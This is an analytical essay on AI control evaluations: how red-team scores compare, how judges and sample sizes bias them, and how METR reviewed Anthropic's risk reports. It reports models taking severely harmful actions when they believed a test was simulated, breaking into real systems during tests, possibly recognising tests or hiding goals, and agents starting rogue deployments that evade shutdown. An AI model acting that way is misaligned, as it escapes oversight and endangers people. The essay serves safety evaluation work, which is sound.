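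Even a model that reasons perfectly could mistake a real environment for a simulated one. If 999 of every 1,000 environments it encounters are simulated, and it sees evidence that is 100 times as likely in a real one, the odds still favour a simulation by 999 to 100, a probability of about 91%. Anthropic's evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was also biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the earlier context, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. But those copies also hadn't seen the instructions that described a simulation, so the difference may not be due to bias alone.

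Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The result therefore doesn't show whether they would do harm only where nobody can get hurt, or would also call a real environment simulated and act harmfully there. Anthropic is cautious about applying the figures to the real world for this reason, and says that designing tests that represent behaviour in deployment is an open research problem.

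As far as Anthropic could tell, the incidents didn't involve scheming. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The incidents still matter for control evaluations because testers there deliberately have a model attempt something harmful, and a fault in the barrier around the test would let that model act outside it. Testers should check the barrier separately before they start, since neither the instructions nor the model's own statements are evidence that it works.

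A model's confusion about whether its situation is real could also affect the result. This matters less for the attacking model, because the red team has told it to attack in any case. But a trusted model that reviews the attacker's work might let a harmful action through in deployment because it wrongly believes the whole situation is an exercise. A test in a simulated environment would be unlikely to expose this weakness, because there the belief would be correct.

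## Can the scores of different control evaluations be compared?

The scores of two sets of safeguards cannot be compared in the way the fuel consumption of two cars can, because they do not come from the same test. A hostile model would adapt to the safeguards it faced, so a red team has to adapt to each set too. Each score therefore depends on both the safeguards and the red team.

Suppose that two red teams each attack two systems, and that their best attacks succeed at these invented rates:

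| | First red team | Second red team |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 5% | 30% |
| System B | 10% | 15% |

A looks twice as safe as B against the first team and half as safe against the second. Someone who saw all four figures would probably choose B, because a scheming model would use the best attack available. The worst known result is 30% for A and 15% for B. But if A's developer had hired only the first team and B's developer only the second, the published scores would be 5% for A and 15% for B, and A would look three times as safe as B.

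The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap on a single system in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes tests of whether an outsider could take over an AI agent through the data it reads. The strongest existing attack on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked 11% of the time. A red team that designed new attacks for this model succeeded 81% of the time on tasks it hadn't practiced on. The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor did, so a test limited to those attacks would have shown mainly progress. The adversary here was an outsider rather than the model, but the scoring problem is the same.

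### How RobustBench handles the conflict

Researchers who study image classifiers also need a fixed test and an attacker who adapts. RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues maintain, partly meets both needs by combining several rules.

Every entry faces the same attacks within the same limits. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier attacks failed, and does not need its settings adjusted for each model. The organisers run the test themselves instead of relying on entrants' reported numbers.

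A standard attack is only reliable against certain kinds of defence, so the RobustBench leaderboard restricts which models can enter. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models that make random choices while classifying, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each image. These designs make standard attacks less effective, often without making the model much more robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can sometimes help and that their restrictions may bias the leaderboard. They would rather test some defences reliably than admit all of them and greatly overestimate the robustness of a few. They plan to relax the rules if reliable standard tests for the other designs appear.

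Entrants must also publish a paper about their method and share the trained model, at least with the organisers. The leaderboard may list a model temporarily without this, but marks its score as unverified.

Finally, scores can fall, because anyone may submit a stronger attack. A separate column shows the lowest robust accuracy found so far. One model's creators had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. The only one of AutoAttack's attacks that doesn't use gradients had done suspiciously well, so the organisers reran it with 30 restarts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now gives a warning whenever that attack lowers the accuracy left by the others by more than 0.2 points.

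### Which rules could a control testbed adopt?

UK AISI built ControlArena to make control experiments repeatable. It is a testbed, meaning a reusable set of environments, tasks and scoring rules, and could serve as the basis for a leaderboard. Most of RobustBench's rules have a counterpart there, but nearly all of them would leave something out.

| RobustBench's rule | Counterpart in a control testbed | What it would exclude |
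|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits and images | Fixed red-team powers, harms and tasks | Deployments and harms unlike those in the testbed |
| A standard set of attacks | An automated red team with a fixed budget | Attacks that take human insight or longer preparation |
| No defences that the standard attacks can't test | Only safeguards that organisers can run again and again | Human reviewers and a company's own infrastructure |
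| No random choices | Safeguards that always act the same way | Random selection of tasks for human review |
| A public method and a shared model | Published code, instructions and model versions | Safeguards that a company keeps secret |
| Stronger attacks lower the score | The same | Nothing |

The rule against randomness would be a mistake. Random checks can work even if their frequency isn't kept secret from the model. A control evaluation already measures a rate over many runs, so randomness only means that the organisers need more runs. Leaving out human reviewers is a more serious loss, because many developers would rely on them. A testbed could assume that reviewers catch, say, 80% of attacks, but part of the score would then reflect that assumption.

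Publishing the code for safeguards conflicts with Balesni and colleagues' advice to keep safeguard details secret from the model, because the code may end up in the training data of later models. A compromise would be to follow RobustBench, which lets entrants give their trained model to the organisers without releasing it publicly.

The last rule is the most useful one to copy, but it puts older entries at a disadvantage. Safeguards that five teams have attacked over two years tend to score worse than equally good safeguards that entered last month. A leaderboard should therefore show how many teams have attacked each entry and how long they spent on it.

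### When do two success rates measure the same thing?

Researchers often compare the success rates of attacks on language models across different studies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are meaningless, and they give two conditions that together are enough to make one meaningful:

- **Conceptual coherence:** The two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. To check this, readers need to know what counted as success, which goals the attackers pursued, and under what conditions they worked.
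- **Measurement validity:** Each rate must be an accurate measure of the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

Nobody running a medical trial would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. A well-known study made a similar comparison when it reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older attack on 31%. The researchers had sampled 392 answers to each request for the new attack and picked the most promising one, but had sampled only one answer for the old attack. A request that gets a harmful answer only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so much of the difference may come from the number of tries.

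Chouldechova and colleagues then sent unaltered requests to a different model 50 times each, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. The best of 17 elaborate attacks in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, also with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't strictly comparable either.

Control evaluations could easily repeat this mistake. Say that one evaluation reports that 1% of attacks succeed, and another reports that 10% of deployments end in harm, where each deployment gives the model 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, the second system's failure rate per attempt is

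1 − 0.9^(1/50) ≈ 0.2%.

The second system is about five times as safe per attempt, although its published score is ten times as high.

Even this conversion is unreliable when some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In CAISI's tests, the average success rate of attacks on five harmful tasks was 57% with one attempt per task and 80% with 25. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, all 25 would almost never have failed, but success rates differed widely between the tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab suggests reporting the whole distribution of success rates across tasks, because it determines the result for any number of attempts.

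The goals also have to be real harms. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that one study had used to test whether models broke a company's rules on political activity. They judged that answering only one of the requests would clearly have broken the rules, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A control evaluation would have the same flaw if its side tasks included actions that do no damage.

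### Judges, small samples and changing models

An automated judge can make equally safe systems look different. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly labels 76% of the first system's successes and counts 16% of its failures as successes, while for the second system these figures are 90% and 30%.

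False alarms matter even more when attacks rarely succeed, as they should in a control evaluation. If 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge recognises 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, the measured success rate will be about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the counted successes will be false. If the judge wrongly flags only 0.5% of the failures for another system with the same true success rate, that system will score about 1.4% and look twice as safe.

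*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared several automated judges with more than 6,000 human labels and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. That probably overstates the problem, because people labelled only outputs that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the many easy refusals. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, compared two popular judges on more than five million outputs. The gap between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several judges and checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence.

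Small samples add more uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds on 75 of 150 requests could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 58%. Lower rates are even harder to compare. Suppose attacks succeed in 3 of 300 trials against one system and 9 of 300 against another, a threefold difference. If the systems were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in seven.

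The system under test may also change. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without announcing it, so nobody can tell which version a study tested. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety tests, treats the model version, its instructions, its settings and its access to tools as part of what a score describes. If a study doesn't report one of these, two success rates that look comparable may measure different things. A control evaluation may involve an untrusted model, a trusted reviewer, the red team's AI helpers and a judge, and an update to any of them could change the score even if the developer hasn't changed its safeguards.

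### Why safety needs a second score

A leaderboard needs to score systems on usefulness as well as risk, because safeguards that block every action would rank first on risk alone. For a similar reason, RobustBench shows accuracy on unaltered images beside robust accuracy. For language models, Stanford AIMS Lab recommends including harmless requests in the test, because otherwise a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive would appear robust.

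The tasks used to measure usefulness must be hard enough that a weak, trusted model can't do all of them. Otherwise, the safest choice would be to use that model for everything, and researchers would learn nothing from the testbed about how to control a stronger one. In the research agenda for its Alignment Project, UK AISI asks for main tasks that the best models do reasonably well and weaker models do much worse.

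With two scores, some systems become impossible to rank. These figures are invented:

| Safeguards | Risk of the named harm | Tasks completed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 950 |
| C | 2% | 900 |
| D | 1% | 700 |
| E | 3% | 850 |
| Block everything | 0% | 0 |

E is worse than C on both scores, so nobody should choose it. Among the other options, lower risk always comes with fewer completed tasks, so the choice depends on how bad the harm is. D has one percentage point less risk than C but completes 200 fewer tasks, so it is better than C only if the harm is worse than losing 200/0.01 = 20,000 completed tasks. By the same method, using no safeguards is best if the harm is equivalent to losing fewer than about 130 completed tasks, C is best between 130 and 20,000, D between 20,000 and 70,000, and blocking everything is best above 70,000. A developer and a regulator who agree on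 every number in the table could still choose differently if they disagree about how bad the harm is.

Many safeguards also have an adjustable setting, such as the share of the model's work that goes to human review. A developer could set two systems so that each completes 850 tasks and then compare their risks, but the ranking might reverse if each completed 930. Publishing results at several settings is more informative. Beyer and colleagues similarly advise researchers to match either the budget or the success rate before comparing two attack methods.

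The first row of the table is worth including in any leaderboard. Bunzel notes that RobustBench lists robust models without ordinary ones for comparison, so readers can't see how much accuracy was lost in making the models robust.

### Tuning safeguards to a public test

When people try to score well on a measure, it often becomes a worse measure of what they care about (Goodhart's law). *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the weaknesses of benchmarks, along with test questions that leak into training data. Beyer and colleagues describe a defence that its creators had trained against one well-known attack. The defence held up fairly well against other attacks with the same kind of target, but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently.

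Attacks can also overfit to a test. Researchers had tried new attacks on the model of Mądry and colleagues so often that the two best attacks on RobustBench's list differed by only 0.03 percentage points. Croce and colleagues suggest testing attacks on many models instead.

The simplest precaution is to keep some tasks hidden. Developers can then tune their safeguards on the public tasks, while the organisers score them on the hidden ones. But each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks, so a developer who submits fifty versions can still tune to them. Organisers therefore have to limit submissions or replace the tasks from time to time. Hiding tasks also doesn't stop developers from tuning to the testbed's standard red team. Safeguards designed to stop that team may stop it on new tasks too, and still fail against a different red team.

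CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* gives a reason to use fresh red teams. It reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to take over agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. CAISI values such contests partly because the best models increasingly resist known attacks, so testing them with a fixed list of attacks reveals less and less.

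Scores from different years can't be compared directly when the red team has become stronger, because a stronger team makes new safeguards look worse. Organisers could correct for this by having each new team also attack an old reference system. For example, the reference system's failure rate might rise from 5% under the original team to 15% under the new one. New safeguards with a 10% failure rate against the new team would then probably be better than the reference system, even though 10% is worse than its original 5%.

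This correction assumes that red teams differ only in strength. Stanford AIMS Lab's basic model of robustness makes a similar assumption:

P(the system resists an attack) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's robustness, b is the strength of the attack, and a is a positive number that measures how sharply the attack separates robust systems from weak ones. A system with a higher θ is more likely to resist each attack, so this model cannot produce the reversal between systems A and B. If a reversal occurs and isn't due to chance, no single number per system can describe the results, and the organisers should publish each system's score against each red team.

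We don't know how often this would happen in control evaluations. In CAISI's contest, attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the less robust ones too, but not the other way round. This offers some encouragement, because it is roughly what we would expect if the models differed mostly along one scale.

### The case for simpler tests

Schwinn and colleagues think researchers should prioritize comparable results over realistic ones. In their view, research on robustness made little progress for a decade because people pursued better scores without testing them rigorously, and research on language models is about to repeat this with vaguer goals and more expensive experiments. They want shared leaderboards, open models that don't change, and separate tests for each kind of harm. They also suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions of their models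 for guaranteed periods.

One of their proposed tests uses a model that holds a secret key and must reveal it only in response to a particular hidden input. The designers know that a successful attack exists, and a simple program can check whether the model has revealed the key, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful. A control testbed could use a similar task, in which the red team's model has to get a secret string past the safeguards.

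Schwinn and colleagues also state the main objections to their position. Real attackers face whole systems with many parts, and a simplified test may leave out the part that fails. People have found serious weaknesses in language models that automated tests missed. Good scores on a simple task could therefore create a false sense of security. They present their approach as a complement to realistic testing.

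A flawed measure can still help a field improve. Beyer and colleagues mention that image generators advanced rapidly while researchers used measures that often disagreed with human judgement. But people could see that the pictures were getting better, whereas a developer can't see whether its safeguards would stop a schemer. A simple public test is therefore a reasonable way to find out which of two monitoring methods deserves more research. But a developer who wants to show that a particular deployment is safe still needs a red team that adapts its attacks to that deployment's safeguards.

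Schwinn and colleagues also doubt that outsiders will correct mistaken scores as often as they did for image classifiers. Re-testing a defence for a language model takes much more time and computing power, so many researchers will lack the means or the incentive. They wrote this in 2025, and automated red teams may since have made re-testing easier. But if Schwinn and colleagues are right, a control leaderboard couldn't rely on volunteers to find its mistakes and would have to pay people to attack the top entries.

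## How much weight do developers and outside reviewers give such tests?

Anthropic has published assessments of the risk from its models since October 2025, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. Each time, both concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low or very low. Tests of safeguards contributed to that conclusion, but the models' limited capabilities seem to have mattered more.

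### Two ratings of "very low"

The first assessment was a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Claude Opus 4 might contribute significantly to a catastrophe through misaligned actions of its own. They rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and made three general claims:

1. The model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that took more than tens of minutes of independent work.
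2. On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two claims are about whether the model could scheme, and the third is about whether it would. Bowman and colleagues didn't think these claims were enough, so they also examined each of the nine most likely routes to a catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of later models, and the safeguards against it.

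In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed with the report's overall rating and first claim, and "mostly" agreed with the other two claims. Their main objection was that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing down its reasoning about them, so people who read its reasoning would see little sign of a problem. They thought this was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were so limited.

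The reviewers also found that Anthropic hadn't explained how complex an act of sabotage would need to be to damage its safety research or poison its training data. That complexity depends on the company's safeguards, and METR thought existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were no safeguards. It advised Anthropic to test its monitoring on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents that people had already found. METR considered running its own test of the monitoring, but its examples didn't closely match the behaviour that Anthropic was monitoring for, so it had to rely on Anthropic's evidence of the monitoring's accuracy.

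Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. It based its argument on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the new model's alignment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. The model might have recognised the alignment tests as tests, and METR noted that the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour, which suggested that they might have missed more.

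METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are only weak evidence against scheming. If a schemer had a 90% chance of doing nothing noticeable in its first few weeks, an uneventful start would lower the odds that the model is a schemer by about a tenth.

### The claims in the August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to mid-July. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims and is mainly about Claude Mythos 5 and another model called Model 2.

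| Claim | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Ability |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Tendency |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment that is pervasive is very unlikely | Tendency |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that depends on context is low | Tendency |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Safeguards |
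| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Safeguards |
| 7. The threat modelling is sufficient | Completeness |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low | Tampering |

Tests of safeguards support the fifth and sixth claims. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models, how it evaluates that monitoring, and what other measures can block an action. The seventh claim corresponds to an assumption made in control evaluations, that the developer's list of harms is complete.

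A model with pervasive misalignment would pursue the wrong goals in every context, which makes it the closest of these cases to the schemer that a control evaluation assumes. Anthropic is more confident that its model doesn't have this problem ("very unlikely") than that its safeguards would work if it did ("somewhat likely"). Suppose, for illustration, that these phrases mean a 2% chance of misalignment and a 60% chance that the safeguards work. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, before allowing for the model's limited abilities. A control evaluation assumes that the model is misaligned, which would raise the risk to 40%. Most of the reassurance in this example therefore comes from the belief that the model isn't misaligned.

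Anthropic bases that belief on four weaker ones. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, taken separately, each lead it to consider pervasive misalignment unlikely. Its experiments with adversarially designed training and the way it trained these models each lead it to consider such misalignment only somewhat unlikely. Four modest pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case if they would not all be misleading for the same reason. But if Anthropic's models were good at concealing their aims, both the record of earlier models and the tests of the new ones would look better than they should.

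In February, the previous edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had rated the risk from misalignment "very low". The August edition raised this to "low", although Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support the old rating. The change therefore looks more like a loss of confidence than the discovery of a particular danger. The limitations that Anthropic lists point the same way:

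- The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.
- They might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

Each of these would make the true risk higher than the estimate.

The August edition also discloses some lapses. Mowshowitz's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), highlights one in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. Even an excellent result in a test of the monitoring would provide no evidence about unmonitored agents.

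### METR's verdict in October

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

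| Assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Very low | Agreed | The model might hide its goals without written reasoning |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed | The model might have recognised the alignment tests |
| August 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and others | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | The evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment |

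An argument from limited capabilities gets weaker with every more capable model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could covertly cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, a 10% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. (All three figures are invented.) The risk is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1%.

If the chance that the next model has the ability is 60% and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 3%. To get it back to 0.1%, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50% to about 1.7%. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 180 trials without a failure to support that figure, and the red team would have to be at least as good at attacking as the new model.

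So the October verdict gives little reassurance about later models. Once a developer can no longer point to its models' limitations, it needs much better evidence that the models are aligned or that the safeguards work. Control evaluations can provide evidence only about the safeguards. They have been a minor part of the argument so far, but they would then become a major part, just as a red team would find it harder to match the model.

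### Four companies at once

METR has also tried assessing several companies together, and published the results in May 2026 as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

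METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). These roughly match the three factors of ability, tendency and harm.

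METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against efforts to shut them down. The main limit on the risk was again what the agents were able to do. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026.

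Some of the evidence came from an exercise much like a control evaluation. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) says that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model and found weaknesses in the monitoring that current models would have great difficulty exploiting. A strict control evaluation would have counted those weaknesses as a failure of the safeguards. METR instead asked which of the researcher's advantages a real model would share. That gives a better estimate of the present risk, but it will go out of date as models gain the advantages they now lack.

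### Where a control evaluation fits among Apollo Research's four claims

Anthropic chose the claims in its own reports, whereas Apollo Research proposed four claims in October 2026 for every developer of frontier models. Apollo's claims focus on one kind of scheming, in which a model tries to subvert the alignment or control of itself or its successors.

| What the developer should be able to claim | What a control evaluation could add |
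|---|---|
| Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion | Nothing |
| Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | Almost nothing, because the red team supplies the intention |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | An estimate of how many attempts the developer would have missed |
| The developer would detect subversive reasoning | Direct evidence, if the attacking model has to reason about its attack |

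The third claim needs more support than an empty incident log. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability d, and the attempts are independent, it misses all k of them with probability (1 − d)^k. If d is 50%, a clean log makes five or more attempts unlikely, since the chance of missing all five is only about 3%. If d is 5%, the log would still be clean about one time in twenty after 58 attempts. A developer that hasn't measured d doesn't know which case it is in, and a control evaluation is one way to measure d.

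A control evaluation is mainly supposed to show that an attempt would fail, but none of the four claims covers this. A developer that could prove the first three claims wouldn't need to show it. But nobody can prove them yet, and detecting an attempt doesn't help much if the damage is already done. It would make sense to add a fifth claim, that the safeguards would stop an attempt in time.

### What the reviewers could see

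An outside reviewer can weigh only the evidence a developer shares. For the 2025 pilot, METR saw the full report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and some of the underlying data. Anthropic (2025) removed passages from the public version if they would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. METR considered these redactions reasonable.

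METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for instance that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a dangerous ability. It wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had interviewed only one by the time of writing. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models.

Even so, METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

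Something similar happened in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found the fourth incident in which its models broke into real systems during tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the incident, and staff came across the missing records while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Both times, the company found the problem itself, but only because an outsider had asked to see the evidence.

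For the October 2026 review, METR had much less information. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review began before Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators greater access.

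In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had more access for this study, but it also had to keep more secret. It could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and describe the important ones in general terms. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they can't check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it.

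### Is outside review a real check?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR doesn't take cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also recently received $10 million through a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and helped write the pilot risk report.

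Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR acknowledges in its Frontier Risk Report that any of the four companies could have left the project without a public announcement until it approved the use of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also says that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged. It sometimes left out an unflattering point that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

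How much these ties matter depends on what METR would do if the risk were high. Suppose METR would endorse a "low" rating 95% of the time when the risk really is low, and 30% of the time when the risk is high. An endorsement then divides the odds that the risk is high by about 3.2. If reluctance to upset the company raised the second figure from 30% to 80%, an endorsement would divide those odds by only about 1.2, and readers would learn almost nothing from it.

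METR's record suggests that it doesn't approve Anthropic's reports automatically. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's October review of misalignment was also blunt. But METR has yet to reject Anthropic's overall rating of the risk from misalignment, so it isn't known what would happen if it did.

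The August report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A favourable review would be weak evidence, because Claude is the model under suspicion.

Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the talk of verification is premature, because the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers have to trust them only not to lie, and can judge the evidence for themselves. Publication would also let other scientists tell a careful evaluator from a lenient one, which partly answers Gyges' concern about conflicts of interest. The November redactions show that current practice is far from what Cotra wants.

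Apollo Research faces the same problem in its pilot at OpenAI. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that placing evaluators inside companies may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Such an explanation doesn't give outsiders the evidence, but it should help them judge how much a favourable finding is worth.

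A control evaluation could meet Cotra's standard more easily than a rating such as "low" can. A developer could publish which harm it tested for, what the red team was allowed to do, how long the team spent, how many trials it ran and how many attacks succeeded, while keeping the design of its safeguards secret. Outsiders would still have to trust that the test took place as described, but they could argue about whether the red team was strong enough, and another team could try to do better.
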